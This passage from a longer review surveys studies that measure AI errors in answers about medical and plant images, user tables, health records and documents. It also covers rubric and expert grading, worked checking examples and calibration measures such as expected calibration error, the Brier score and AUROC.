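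Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. The best systems passed eight of the 32 cases and the worst passed five, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These figures are weak evidence of everyday accuracy, because Sharma and colleagues selected cases with features they expected to mislead a system. No doctors took the test for comparison. The researchers may offer paid evaluations on the unpublished cases, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

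The physicians rated most free-text answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy (40% of the total), clinical reasoning (30%), thoroughness (15%) and relevance (15%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had the lowest average for accuracy, 2.05, but its average for reasoning was 2.45, close to those of several other systems. It could misread a scan and still give a reasonable argument based on that reading. The published averages are not entirely consistent. With these weights, DeepSeek Vision's four ratings come to about 2.6, but its reported overall score is 2.24, perhaps because some answers received only an overall score.

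The form of the question also affected whether a system passed. Six cases appeared as both multiple-choice and free-text questions, and in 16 of the 42 resulting pairs of answers, a system passed one version and failed the other. The list of options sometimes helped. For a patient with two fractures, four systems chose the right option, but only two identified both fractures in free text. But a system could pass a free-text question by mentioning every reasonable treatment without committing to one.

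A common fault was to report one abnormality and stop looking. On one hip X-ray, all seven systems missed the same second fracture. Sharma and colleagues propose measuring this fault directly:

secondary-finding recall = findings reported ÷ findings that experts identified in the image

An answer that reports one of two fractures would score 0.5. Like coverage in FACTS, this measure does not account for invented findings. *ClinEdge* also includes an X-ray taken after surgery for which systems described a fracture and a repair that had never existed.

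### Twenty-seven patient photographs

In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o and two open models 27 photographs of patients with rare diseases, taken from published papers. They asked the models to name the most obvious visible features using terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, and to give each term's identifier. The ontology is a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 terms for phenotypes, which are observable characteristics such as an extra finger.

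A panel of three senior genetics specialists decided which terms each photograph required. The results were:

| Model | Photographs correct | Terms given | Wrong identifier | Fabricated term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 of 27 (48%) | 117 | 67 (57.3%) | 40 (34.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 of 27 (18%) | 56 | 46 (82%) | 18 (32%) |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 4 of 27 (15%) | 63 | 62 (98%) | 26 (41%) |

A term that doesn't exist can't have a correct identifier, so the last two columns may count some terms twice and shouldn't be added together.

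A photograph counted as correct if the model gave all of the required terms. Extra terms carried no penalty, so the test measured only coverage. GPT-4o gave more than four terms per photograph and the Llama models about two, so GPT-4o had more chances to include the required ones. GPT-4o's score of 13 might well have been lower under a rule like the one in FACTS, which also penalises contradictions.

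Zhong and colleagues tested the model's knowledge of the vocabulary, counting a term as fabricated if they couldn't find it on the vocabulary's website. A term missing from the website might still describe something in the photograph, and a genuine term with the right identifier might name a feature the patient doesn't have. The 34.2% is therefore not the rate at which GPT-4o reported symptoms that patients didn't have. The identifiers, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory, follow no pattern that a model could learn.

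The researchers consider these errors less dangerous than a wrong diagnosis, because anyone can look up an identifier and diagnostic software would not recognise an invented term. This is reasonable as long as someone does the checking.

The panel drafted the list of terms used as reference answers, then finalised it after seeing answers from 20 junior doctors, half of whom had received GPT-4o's suggestions. Those suggestions may have shifted the final list towards GPT-4o's wording, although the early draft limits this risk. The photographs were also publicly available, so some may have been in the models' training data.

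### Misread images, invented findings and bad inferences

For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of them. In 34 of the 44, the model had misunderstood an image. The models did much better when given an expert's written description of the images, which suggests that their main difficulty was reading the images.

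*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025) points more towards faulty inference. Two neurologists took 100 wrong answers about neurological cases and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning from features that the model had seen correctly | 51% |
| Misperceived image | 27% |
| Invented finding | 13% |
| Missing medical knowledge | 9% |

Errors about the image account for 40% here, compared with 77% in the other study. The two figures measure different things, since one counts faulty steps and the other assigns each wrong answer a single cause. If an answer misread a scan and then reasoned badly, a count of steps would include an error in each category, but the neurologists' count would include only one. The neurologists also looked only at wrong answers, so their figures don't measure how often a correct diagnosis came with an invented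 finding.

*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gives examples of two of these faults. In one case, a cavernoma (a cluster of abnormal blood vessels) in the patient's brain had bled. The model made false observation claims, describing cysts and a tapeworm head that were not there, and diagnosed a parasitic infection from them. In a case of tick-borne encephalitis, the model correctly identified the fever, the abnormal scan and the relevant antibodies, but made a false linking claim by attributing them to a different disease.

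Experts can judge only the reasoning that a model writes down. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) sorts the errors in GPT-5's written explanations of medical images into categories limited to faults visible in the text. This classification can show that an explanation misdescribes a scan, but not that the misdescription caused the wrong diagnosis.

*Trick-or-Treat* (2026), an evaluation that uses synthetic medical images, provides results for some of the newest models. In one part, the models described clinical photographs without any accompanying X-ray:

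| Model | Invented a finding (40 photographs, mostly normal or harmless) | Missed a finding (40 photographs, often more serious) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 27.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 invented the fewest findings on the harmless photographs and missed the most on the serious ones, so its ranking depends on which of these errors a test counts. The groups are small, so a single photograph changes a rate by 2.5 points. The rates may also differ on real patients' photographs.

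These results are worrying for anyone who sends a photograph of something harmless, since the models often described significant abnormalities that weren't there. Adding an X-ray as a second image generally reduced errors when it matched the photograph, but when it didn't match, the models generally invented more.

### Plants and insects

Outside medicine, graders can often compare an answer with a specialist's identification. The brown insect in the FACTS suite is a skipper butterfly of the genus *Racta*, but in the sample answer that Cheng and colleagues discuss, a model placed it in *Thymelicus*. The model had the right family and correctly cited the hooked antennae, but all skippers have those, so they can't distinguish one genus from another. The wrong genus then led the model to suggest two species common in Europe, although this butterfly lives in South and Central America.

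Automatic grading is harder when the same plant or pest has several names. In *MIRAGE* (2025), an agricultural benchmark, users ask about plants, diseases and pests in their photographs. (The benchmark is unrelated to the mirages that Asadi and colleagues studied.) An AI judge compares a model's identification with an expert's answer. The judge also receives the scientific name and a list of common names, so it can accept a correct answer that uses a different name. A separate task tests advice on what to do about the problem.

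*Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026) grades answers about diseased crops more finely. An AI judge receives the true disease, its severity, expert-verified symptoms and the recommended treatment. It gives separate scores from 0 to 5 for identification of the disease, safety, usefulness of the advice, and agreement with the visible symptoms. When scoring agreement with the symptoms, it must penalise invented symptoms more heavily than missing ones. An answer that names the right disease but describes spots that aren't there can therefore get full marks for identification and still lose marks for agreement with the symptoms.

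With a confirmed identification, researchers can also test whether a general-purpose model improves on more specialised software. For *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), researchers combined two image classifiers with a vision-language model that could overrule them. The results on 715 images depended heavily on the model:

- The classifiers disagreed on 29 images. Google's open model Gemma was right on 82.8% of these, while the better classifier was right on 69.0%.
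- Qwen, another open model, overruled both classifiers on 54 images and was right on just 1.9% of them, which is one image. Gemma overruled both only once.

When the classifiers agreed, they were right 99.6% of the time, so overruling them would almost always be wrong. Qwen's main fault was overruling them 54 times.

The reference identifications can be wrong as well. In *AgroGround* (2026), a plant pathologist who had not helped label the images checked 300 items from a benchmark of plant diseases and pests, and agreed with the benchmark on 249 (83%). Among 159 images labeled as showing a particular problem, the pathologist couldn't see it in 25 and was unsure about 4. The plant may have had the problem without showing it in the photograph, or the label may have been wrong. Either way, a model that truthfully reported no visible sign of the problem would have lost marks. The check relied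 on one specialist, who may also have made mistakes.

### Errors that no one listed

A rubric covers what its writers expected to matter, so it can miss errors in anything else a model adds. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how much rubrics for written medical questions miss. They took answers from OpenAI's o3, inserted one error into each without changing anything else, and graded the original and altered versions with the same rubric. The questions contained no images, but the grading method is similar to that of FACTS.

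On all three benchmarks they tested, the most common result was that both versions got the same score. The researchers summarised the results with this measure:

discrimination = share of pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A rubric that always detects the error scores 1, and one that never detects it scores 0.5. The best result was 0.599, on OpenAI's HealthBench, which has about 11 criteria per question. HealthBench Professional, which has about two, scored little better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians who reviewed the errors agreed that such mistakes could change a patient's treatment.

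Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add a criterion for each type of error, which caught 90.6% of invented studies and statistics. However, the judge also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially if they had appeared after its training data ended. This remedy also requires knowing in advance which types of error to look for.

Farrow and colleagues' other remedy was to split each answer into claims and search the web for evidence on each claim. They applied it to 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. The system picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. They can't tell how many of these were false alarms, because nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors.

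A web search is less useful for an answer about a photograph. It can confirm what magnesium deficiency looks like, but not the pH of this user's soil or the colour of the newest leaves. A system that rejected every claim without web support would reject the invented pH, but might also reject the true observation that the plant is in a clay pot.

Treating every finding outside the reference list as false would cause the same problem. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026) compared the image findings that models reported with a list taken from published case reports. The list had no match for 89% of o4-mini's findings and 94% of Claude's. But 38% of the findings in a reference dialogue generated from the same reports also had no match, often because the wording or level of detail differed. The models' much higher figures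 suggest that they invented many findings, though probably fewer than 89% or 94%.

A grader could avoid both mistakes by marking each claim as supported, contradicted, or impossible to establish from the evidence. The invented pH would fall into the last group. The grader could confirm the clay pot by looking at the photograph.

### Cost and agreement between graders

The methods differ in what they cost, how reliable they are and what they overlook:

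| Method | Main cost | Evidence on reliability | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric with an automated judge (Cheng and colleagues) | People write each rubric once, and the judge can then grade any number of models | People rejected over a third of the contradictions it reported | Unlisted inventions that conflict with nothing |
| Experts reading whole answers (Sharma and colleagues) | A surgeon and 19 physicians for 224 answers | The panel settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper gives no agreement rate | Faults that the experts overlook, and rare faults, because the sets are small |
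| Expert list of required terms (Zhong and colleagues) | Three specialists for 27 photographs | The panel rarely disagreed | Wrong extra terms |
| Comparison with a known identification (*AgroGround*) | Little, once the labels exist | A specialist agreed with 83% of the labels | Errors in the explanation |
| Web search for each claim (Farrow and colleagues) | Several searches for every answer | It caught about 78% of inserted errors, but flagged something in 55.3% of the originals | Errors about the user's own photograph |

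Experts don't always agree, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, whether an inserted error could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The pairs agreed on 81 of 117 answers (69.2%). Most disagreements were about four types of error, including invented evidence and overconfidence, and agreement rose to 84% when those types were excluded. An invented study may give the reader a false reason to trust a treatment without changing the treatment itself, so reviewers who think only about treatment may dismiss the error. Graders of explanations therefore need separate instructions for judging the evidence and the advice.

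In *ClinEdge*, the panel reviewed grades that the surgeon had already given. This is quicker than grading from scratch, but the surgeon's grades may have influenced the reviewers. Two graders working independently would show how much the result depends on the grader.

People would have less to grade if a judge graded everything first and they reviewed only the contradictions it reported. Going by the validation figures for FACTS, the judge would report roughly 35 contradictions in every 100 passages, and people would confirm 22 and dismiss 13. About six more contradictions would go unnoticed in the other 65 passages. People would therefore review about a third of the passages and find nearly four-fifths of the contradictions. To estimate how many they had missed, they would also need to check a random sample of the passages that the judge had passed.

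## Studies of answers about users' tables, documents and health records

Invented numbers are easier to catch in answers about data than in answers about photographs, provided that someone checks. Anyone with the spreadsheet can redo the calculation behind a claim that sales fell by 12%, and a statement about a document should be traceable to a particular line. But a grader has to look at a leaf and judge whether it is yellow between the veins.

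Claims that link data to a cause are no easier to check. A spreadsheet may show that sales fell without showing why. A watch may record a rising resting heart rate without showing whether illness, stress or a loose strap caused it.

### Checking a summary of six rows

The following table and summary are invented. A bookshop owner uploads six months of figures and asks an AI model what happened in June.

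| Month | Customers | Sales (£) | Days open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 410 | 8,200 | 26 |
| February | 400 | 8,000 | 24 |
| March | 420 | 8,820 | 26 |
| April | (blank) | 8,400 | 25 |
| May | 390 | 7,800 | 26 |
| June | 300 | 6,000 | 20 |

The model replies:

> Sales fell by 23% from May to June. The shop averaged 320 customers a month. Each customer spent less in June than in May. Prices rose by 8% on 1 June. The higher prices caused the drop in sales.

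The owner can check each sentence by recalculating it, by looking for its source in the table, or by asking what further information it would need:

| Sentence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell by 23% | Recalculate: (6,000 − 7,800) ÷ 7,800 | −23.1%, so correct |
| Average of 320 customers | Recalculate: 1,920 ÷ 6 = 320 | Counts April's blank as zero. The five recorded months average 384 |
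| Each customer spent less | Recalculate: 7,800 ÷ 390 and 6,000 ÷ 300 | £20 in both months, so false |
| Prices rose by 8% on 1 June | Look for the source | No cell mentions prices, so this is an invented specific |
| Higher prices caused the drop | Ask for price records and the reason for the closures | The table can't support this |

The owner is most likely to act on the last sentence, but neither a calculation nor a search of the table can show whether it is true. The table suggests another explanation, because the shop opened on 20 days in June instead of 26, a fall of 23%, and took £300 per open day in both months. But the table doesn't show why the shop opened on fewer days. The owner may have been ill, or may have closed on some days because trade was slow.

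The average is an example of silent handling of missing data. Many spreadsheet functions skip blank cells, so they would return 384 with no sign that April is missing. That figure is better than 320, but the reader still needs to know that it covers only five months.

### Changing one cell

The owner can also test whether the summary follows the data by changing one cell and asking the same question in a new chat. It helps to work out beforehand what should change. If the owner changes June's sales from £6,000 to £8,190, the summary should show a 5% rise since May and spending of £27.30 per customer, while the average number of customers should stay the same. If the new summary still shows a drop in sales, the model is not using the new figure.

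A summary can pass this test and still be wrong. After the change, the model might write that higher prices had raised sales, which would fit the new figure but be as unsupported as the original claim. The faulty average would also pass, because the change should not affect it and doesn't. Filling in April's blank with 400 customers would expose the error, because a correct average would rise from 384 to 387, while the one in the summary would jump from 320 to 387.

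As with edited photographs, the owner can make a change that shouldn't matter as a control, such as editing the number of days the shop opened in January. If the claims about June also change, the owner needs to test both versions several times.

### Reading a table or writing code

A model can answer a question about a table in two ways. It can read the table as text, matching each value with its row and column and doing the arithmetic as it writes. Or it can write a short program, run it on the file, and use the output in its reply.

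Language models sometimes misread the tables they are asked about. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted answers that cited a wrong value, confused rows or columns, made up table content or left out a necessary row. They tested nine open models, mostly small ones, and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. On WTQ, a set of questions about tables, the share of answers with such an error ranged from 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout.

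Many of these errors don't show in the final answer. Qwen3-8B made such errors in 14.0% of its WTQ answers, and 46.9% of those answers were still correct. By these figures, about one in twelve of its correct answers contained one of these errors. Telling the model not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything only reduced the error rate from 14.0% to 12.5%. After making an error, a model often repeated it, relying on its own earlier text instead of the table.

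Code removes most of the arithmetic errors and many of the reading errors, but the model still has to detect errors in the data. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a large-scale version of the cell-change test. Data experts wrote programs that damaged clean tables in five ways, for example by deleting values or making an end time earlier than the start time. Other programs calculated the right answer from a repaired copy. Models received the damaged table and passed if they gave the answer for the repaired one.

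The main comparison used 53 tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the nine model set-ups tested:

| Condition of the table | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, code | GPT-4.1, text | GPT-4.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.0 | 100 | 17.0 | 98.1 |
| Missing values | 49.1 | 50.9 | 13.2 | 37.7 |
| Obvious errors or placeholders, such as 9999 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 11.3 | 41.5 |
| Implausible extreme values | 56.2 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
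| Inconsistent formats, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 73.6 | 79.2 | 28.3 | 73.6 |
| Cells that contradict each other | 32.1 | 41.1 | 12.5 | 30.4 |

With code, o4-mini answered every question about clean tables correctly but got about half wrong when values were missing, which was hardly better than when it read the table as text. The prompt told the models to look for all five kinds of damage, so they might do worse on an ordinary user's request. Gu and colleagues observed that code let models apply a routine fix, such as deleting every incomplete row, without working out what was wrong. With code, o4-mini got 67.6% right when the right fix was to delete rows, but 44.8% when it had to work out a value from other cells.

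Using code clearly improves accuracy on long tables. In a separate comparison of table sizes, accuracy without code fell almost to zero on the largest tables, but with code it stayed fairly stable.

RADAR accepts only one answer to each question. A model that pointed out the missing values and asked the data's owner what to do would presumably fail, even though that is often the best response outside a test. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate current products are. The gap between scores on clean and damaged tables is more useful, because it shows why a model that scores well on tidy data may not do as well on a user's own file.

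### When the program runs but the analysis is wrong

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark built on complex real-world data, uses an agent (a model that can take several steps and use tools) with a second check for programs that run but produce a faulty result, such as an empty chart. A plausible wrong number is harder to spot than a crash or an empty chart. *Data Analysis in the Wild* also reports that two specialised table agents scored close to zero in preliminary tests.

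Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, found many errors of that second kind. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 eyes treated for a disease that damages central vision, and compared its work with a published analysis of the same data. The model planned the analysis itself in nine runs and followed the researchers' plan in another nine. Seventeen of the 18 runs finished.

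Some results were very consistent. The estimated median time until an eye reached good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years, whichever way the model worked. Some errors were just as consistent. In all six of the self-planned runs in the Chat and Code modes, a mistake at the boundary of a selection rule left 5,794 eyes in one analysis instead of 5,978. A doctor or the data's owner would have got the same wrong number by asking the model again.

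Even with a good plan, the code could be wrong. In their plan, the researchers left the number of injections out of a statistical model and explained why, but the code included it. In one run, the code then estimated that each additional five letters on the eye chart raised the rate of reaching good vision by 22%, instead of the correct 43%.

The written results matched the program's output in nearly all runs, so checking a number in the summary against that output would have confirmed it, even when the program had analysed the wrong set of eyes or used the wrong formula. Finding such an error requires reading the code or calculating the result independently. The clinician who reviewed the 17 longer narratives rated eight fully satisfactory. Two runs contained clinically important errors.

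Matching the published analysis doesn't prove that an AI's analysis is correct either. Wu and colleagues found that the original model violated one of its own statistical assumptions, and the AI's first analyses didn't test for this. When they asked for diagnostic checks, 17 of 18 runs included a standard check for overlapping variables. A user who knows which check to request can get useful help, but the people most likely to rely on such an agent may not know what to ask for.

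An analysis can also go wrong before the first calculation. *DAComp* (2025) describes an agent that left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Recalculating its averages from those records would not have exposed the problem. In another case, about students with suicidal thoughts, an agent calculated every figure correctly but drew no meaningful conclusion and left out the required limitations and safety notice.

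### Wearable data and laboratory results

In *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents*, Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) studied simple calculations from watch or fitness tracker data separately from requests for advice. They generated 4,000 calculation questions, such as how many steps a user took yesterday, from templates that also contained the code for the answer. They compared a model that read the data as text, one that wrote code in a single step, and an agent that could write code repeatedly and search the web. The agent answered over 84% of these questions correctly.

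They also report that it accurately addressed more than 83% of open-ended questions. A program marked the first set of answers, while people judged the second for qualities such as sound logic and relevant use of data, so the two similar figures rest on different evidence. The data came from four synthetic users modelled on real wearers, and it included realistic gaps.

Google researchers later built a larger system, described in *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026). One part analyses data, another interprets it using medical sources, and a third coaches the user. An earlier version of the paper (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative reply that blends these tasks. It contains two observation claims, that the user's deep sleep is around 12.7% and that their readiness score averages 48.9. It also contains a knowledge claim, that the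 recommended share of deep sleep is 20–25%, and a linking claim, that the low sleep and low score are probably related. The user can recalculate the two averages. But if the watch uses sleep to calculate the readiness score, the relationship may come from the formula and reveal little about the user's health.

To test the data-analysis part, the researchers asked for analysis plans and graded them against a rubric. One item was whether the plan included a check that there was enough data to answer the question. The base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 5.3% on this item and the agent scored 66.5%. The agent had an advantage because its designers had made such checks an explicit goal and had helped develop the rubric. Even so, the base model's low score suggests that a model without such instructions may confidently report a trend from a few nights of sleep data.

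Seven data scientists also wrote 173 tests for the code. The agent passed 75.5% of them on its first attempt, compared with 58.4% for the base model. When the agent could rerun code after an error message, for up to five attempts, it passed 79.0%.

Five doctors then compared health summaries for 30 people, based on wearable data, blood tests and questionnaires:

| Doctors' assessment | Base model | Agent |
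|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant content | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Connected different types of data | 50.0% | 79.4% |
| Credible citations | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| Rated useful or very useful | 30% | 65% |

The doctors judged that 83% of the agent's summaries had little or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. They rated only the text, and nobody tested what happened when people followed the advice. The underlying study had also screened out people with unreliable wearing periods or a lot of missing data, so the summaries may have been easier to write than those for an average user. The main results come from Gemini 2 models, although the researchers report similar gains in data analysis with other companies' models.

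In a separate comparison, 17 ordinary users assessed personalised answers to health questions. They rated the agent's answers trustworthy 96.9% of the time and the base model's 38.7%. The agent scored slightly lower than the base model on whether its answers were grounded in the data (95.6% against 98.6%), so closer use of the users' information can't explain its large lead in trust.

The source of a figure in an AI's explanation may itself be an estimate. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash receives the user's wearable statistics and predictions that a separate model made from sensor data. A statement in Gemini's summary could match a prediction exactly and still be wrong about the person. The prompt tells Gemini to describe the predictions in words instead of quoting them as precise measurements,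 which should make readers less likely to mistake them for test results.

### A correct average and a false cause

Even complete data and correct code can lead to the wrong advice. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) presents a benchmark of statistical traps in causal reasoning. One is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals reverses within each group. The following invented figures show how it could affect someone who asks whether exercise improves their sleep:

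| | Days with exercise | Average sleep | Days without | Average sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 18 | 6.5 hours | 2 | 6.0 hours |
| Weekends | 2 | 8.5 hours | 6 | 8.0 hours |
| All days | 20 | 6.7 hours | 8 | 7.5 hours |

This person slept half an hour longer on exercise days, both during the week and at weekends. In the totals in the bottom row, exercise appears to reduce their sleep by 48 minutes because they exercised mostly on weekdays, when they had to get up early.

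Recalculating the averages would confirm 6.7 and 7.5 hours and so would not reveal the mistake. A user could ask the model to compare weekdays and weekends separately. But the half-hour difference doesn't prove that exercise helps either, since the person may exercise when they feel well. A better test would be to choose exercise days at random for a few weeks.

### Explanations of spinal MRI reports

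A model has less to get wrong when an expert has already interpreted the evidence. In *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma* (2025), Sing, Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the written MRI reports of 20 patients with spinal fractures, each with the prompt "Explain in layman terms with as much detail as possible." Seven spine surgeons then judged whether each explanation was accurate and helpful.

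All seven surgeons rated 11 of the 20 explanations accurate. Six surgeons rated another five accurate, and four or five surgeons rated each of the remaining four accurate. The researchers found no fabricated content. The explanations were easier to read than the reports but still required about a tenth- or eleventh-grade reading level.

This is encouraging evidence about rewording a report, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can read a scan. A radiologist had already found and described the fractures, and the model never saw the images. If the radiologist had missed a fracture, an explanation could have been true to the report and still misinformed the patient. The surgeons' comments point to this dependence on the report. In the disputed cases, they found the original reports too sparse and wanted to see the scans before judging the explanations.

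The single prompt also kept the task narrow by asking only for an explanation of the text. A patient might ask whether they need surgery or when they can return to work, and answering would mean drawing conclusions that the report may not support. The explanations did include some advice about incidental findings, such as cysts, which eight of the reports mentioned. GPT-4o often recommended a specialist for these, but the researchers thought a primary care doctor would have been a better first step.

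Their definition of a hallucination was also narrow, covering only content that was completely made up, false and unrelated to the report, so a distorted version of a real finding would not count. The sample was small. If 14% of such explanations contained a fabrication, a set of 20 would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true fabrication rate could therefore be well above zero, even for this one prompt and type of injury.

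### When a document contradicts what the model learned

To explain a document faithfully, a model sometimes has to set aside what it learned in training. Suppose a blood test shows potassium at 5.2, and the laboratory's report gives a normal range of 3.5–5.3. A model that learned an upper limit of 5.0 may call this result high. Both limits may be legitimate, because laboratories can use different ranges. A good answer would say that the result is within this laboratory's range and could mention that others set the limit lower.

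Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies code generation, sets out the basic test:

1. Ask the model a question without any document and record the answer.
2. Add a document that contradicts this answer, and ask again.
3. Record whether the new answer follows the document, repeats the first answer or does neither.

The first step matters because a document can only contradict a model's knowledge if the model has learned something different.

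The results depend on the document and the task. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) recounts early research in which models often kept to memorised facts even when the prompt contradicted them. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a later study in which coherent evidence in the prompt strongly influenced models. It also describes work on the units inside a model, where those that favour the document and those that favour memory could swap roles after a slight change in the conflict between the two. Adjusting one such unit is therefore unlikely to make a model reliably follow documents.

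*Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on their own knowledge when the supplied passage was less plausible. This can protect a user from an obvious mistake, such as a resting heart rate of 220 in an adult's health record. It can also make a model reject a true but unusual result. As with the blue strawberry, the right answer depends on the question. A model asked what the report says should give the number as printed, but if asked whether the user's heart is healthy, it should question the 220. The document test in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite covers only the first kind of task, where the answer should stick to the supplied text.

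Documents can also contradict each other, as when a hospital letter and a medication list give different doses. *Memory vs. Context?* treats this as a separate kind of conflict. General knowledge can't show which dose the doctor prescribed, even if both are common, so the model should report the disagreement and tell the user to ask the doctor.

The cell-change test also works for documents. In the potassium example, the user could change the laboratory's upper limit from 5.3 to 5.1 and ask again in a new chat. If the model is using the report, its answer for 5.2 should change from normal to high. If the answer is "high" both times, the model is probably using a limit it learned in training.

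## Measurements of stated confidence against accuracy

A researcher can check a single claim against a photograph or a table, but needs many answers, each with its stated confidence, to judge whether a model's confidence is justified.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model diagnoses ten sick plants, states 90% confidence every time and gets six right. Its calibration error is the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, here 90% − 60%, or 30 percentage points. When confidence varies, researchers usually sort the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and combine the gaps:

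expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × gap between confidence and accuracy)

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. It squares the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then averages the squares. Lower is better:

Brier score = [6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 4 × (0.9 − 0)²] ÷ 10 = (0.06 + 3.24) ÷ 10 = 0.33

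If the model had stated 60% each time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) ÷ 10, or 0.24. A model that always states 50% scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so the original model did worse than one whose stated confidence gives no information.

Stating 60% for every plant is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the gardener identify which six diagnoses to trust. A model that stated 90% for the six right diagnoses and 10% for the four wrong ones would have a worse calibration error, 10 points, but a far better Brier score, 0.01. A third measure, AUROC, tests only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always stated 60% scores 0.5, the same as chance,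 and the other scores 1.

### Confidence in a chain of claims

A diagnosis from a photograph usually depends on several claims. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the yellow leaves being the older ones, 95% to magnesium deficiency showing first on older leaves, and 70% to this rule explaining the user's plant. If the three claims are independent and the argument needs all of them, the probability that the argument holds is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 60%. The average of the three, 85%, would greatly overstate it.

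The figure changes somewhat if the errors are related. If they never occur together, the argument fails 10% + 5% + 30% = 45% of the time and holds 55% of the time. If they overlap completely, it holds 70% of the time, which is the maximum because an argument cannot be more certain than its weakest claim. The diagnosis may be a little more likely to be right than the argument, since a model can misread the leaves and still name the right nutrient by luck.

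*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence for what it saw and another for how it reasoned. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, give the formula that combines them, a harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

For 0.9 and 0.7 this gives 0.79, which is above the lower of the two and well above their product, 0.63. Training pushes the combined figure towards the model's actual accuracy, so it may still be well calibrated, but a user shouldn't then read the two parts as ordinary probabilities.

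### Ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers get their confidence figures from five main sources:

| Signal | How to get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Ask the model | It may be much the same for every answer |
| Hedging words | Look for "probably", "clearly" or "wait" | They have no fixed scale |
| Token probabilities | Read the model's internal numbers | Many commercial products don't show them |
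| Agreement | Ask the same question several times | The samples can share an error |
| Trained detector | Train a second program on the model's internal numbers | It may fail on new kinds of question |

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with average token probability on the same answers. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, identified dishes in 100 photographs from four options, first with the photographs intact and then with them degraded in various ways. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. In the four conditions where it made between 7 and 13 mistakes, average token probability separated correct answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.91–0.96 compared with 0.50–0.69.

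Calibration error did not show this difference, because the model was nearly always right and nearly always confident. The paper's main comparison on intact photographs (0.49 for stated confidence, 0.92 for token probability) is weaker than it looks, because at 99% accuracy on 100 photographs it depends on a single wrong answer.

Token probabilities can also be uninformative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's token confidence stayed at about 0.999 across a standard set of questions about photographs.

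Hedging phrases in a model's reasoning don't necessarily signal a drop in its confidence. Yang and colleagues searched the written reasoning of Qwen3-VL-4B for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and found at least one in 22.5% of cases. They measured the model's confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that contained it. Confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and showed no general tendency to fall. A model that stops to correct a mistake may have good reason to be as confident as before, so steady confidence isn't always a fault. To compare hedges in the final reply with accuracy, a researcher has to decide what percentage "probably" stands for, and readers may decide differently.

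### When every sample makes the same mistake

To measure agreement, a researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness in the model's choice of words, then counts how often each answer comes up. A related measure, semantic entropy, first groups replies that mean the same thing and then calculates how spread out the groups are:

entropy = −sum over groups of (share × log₂ share)

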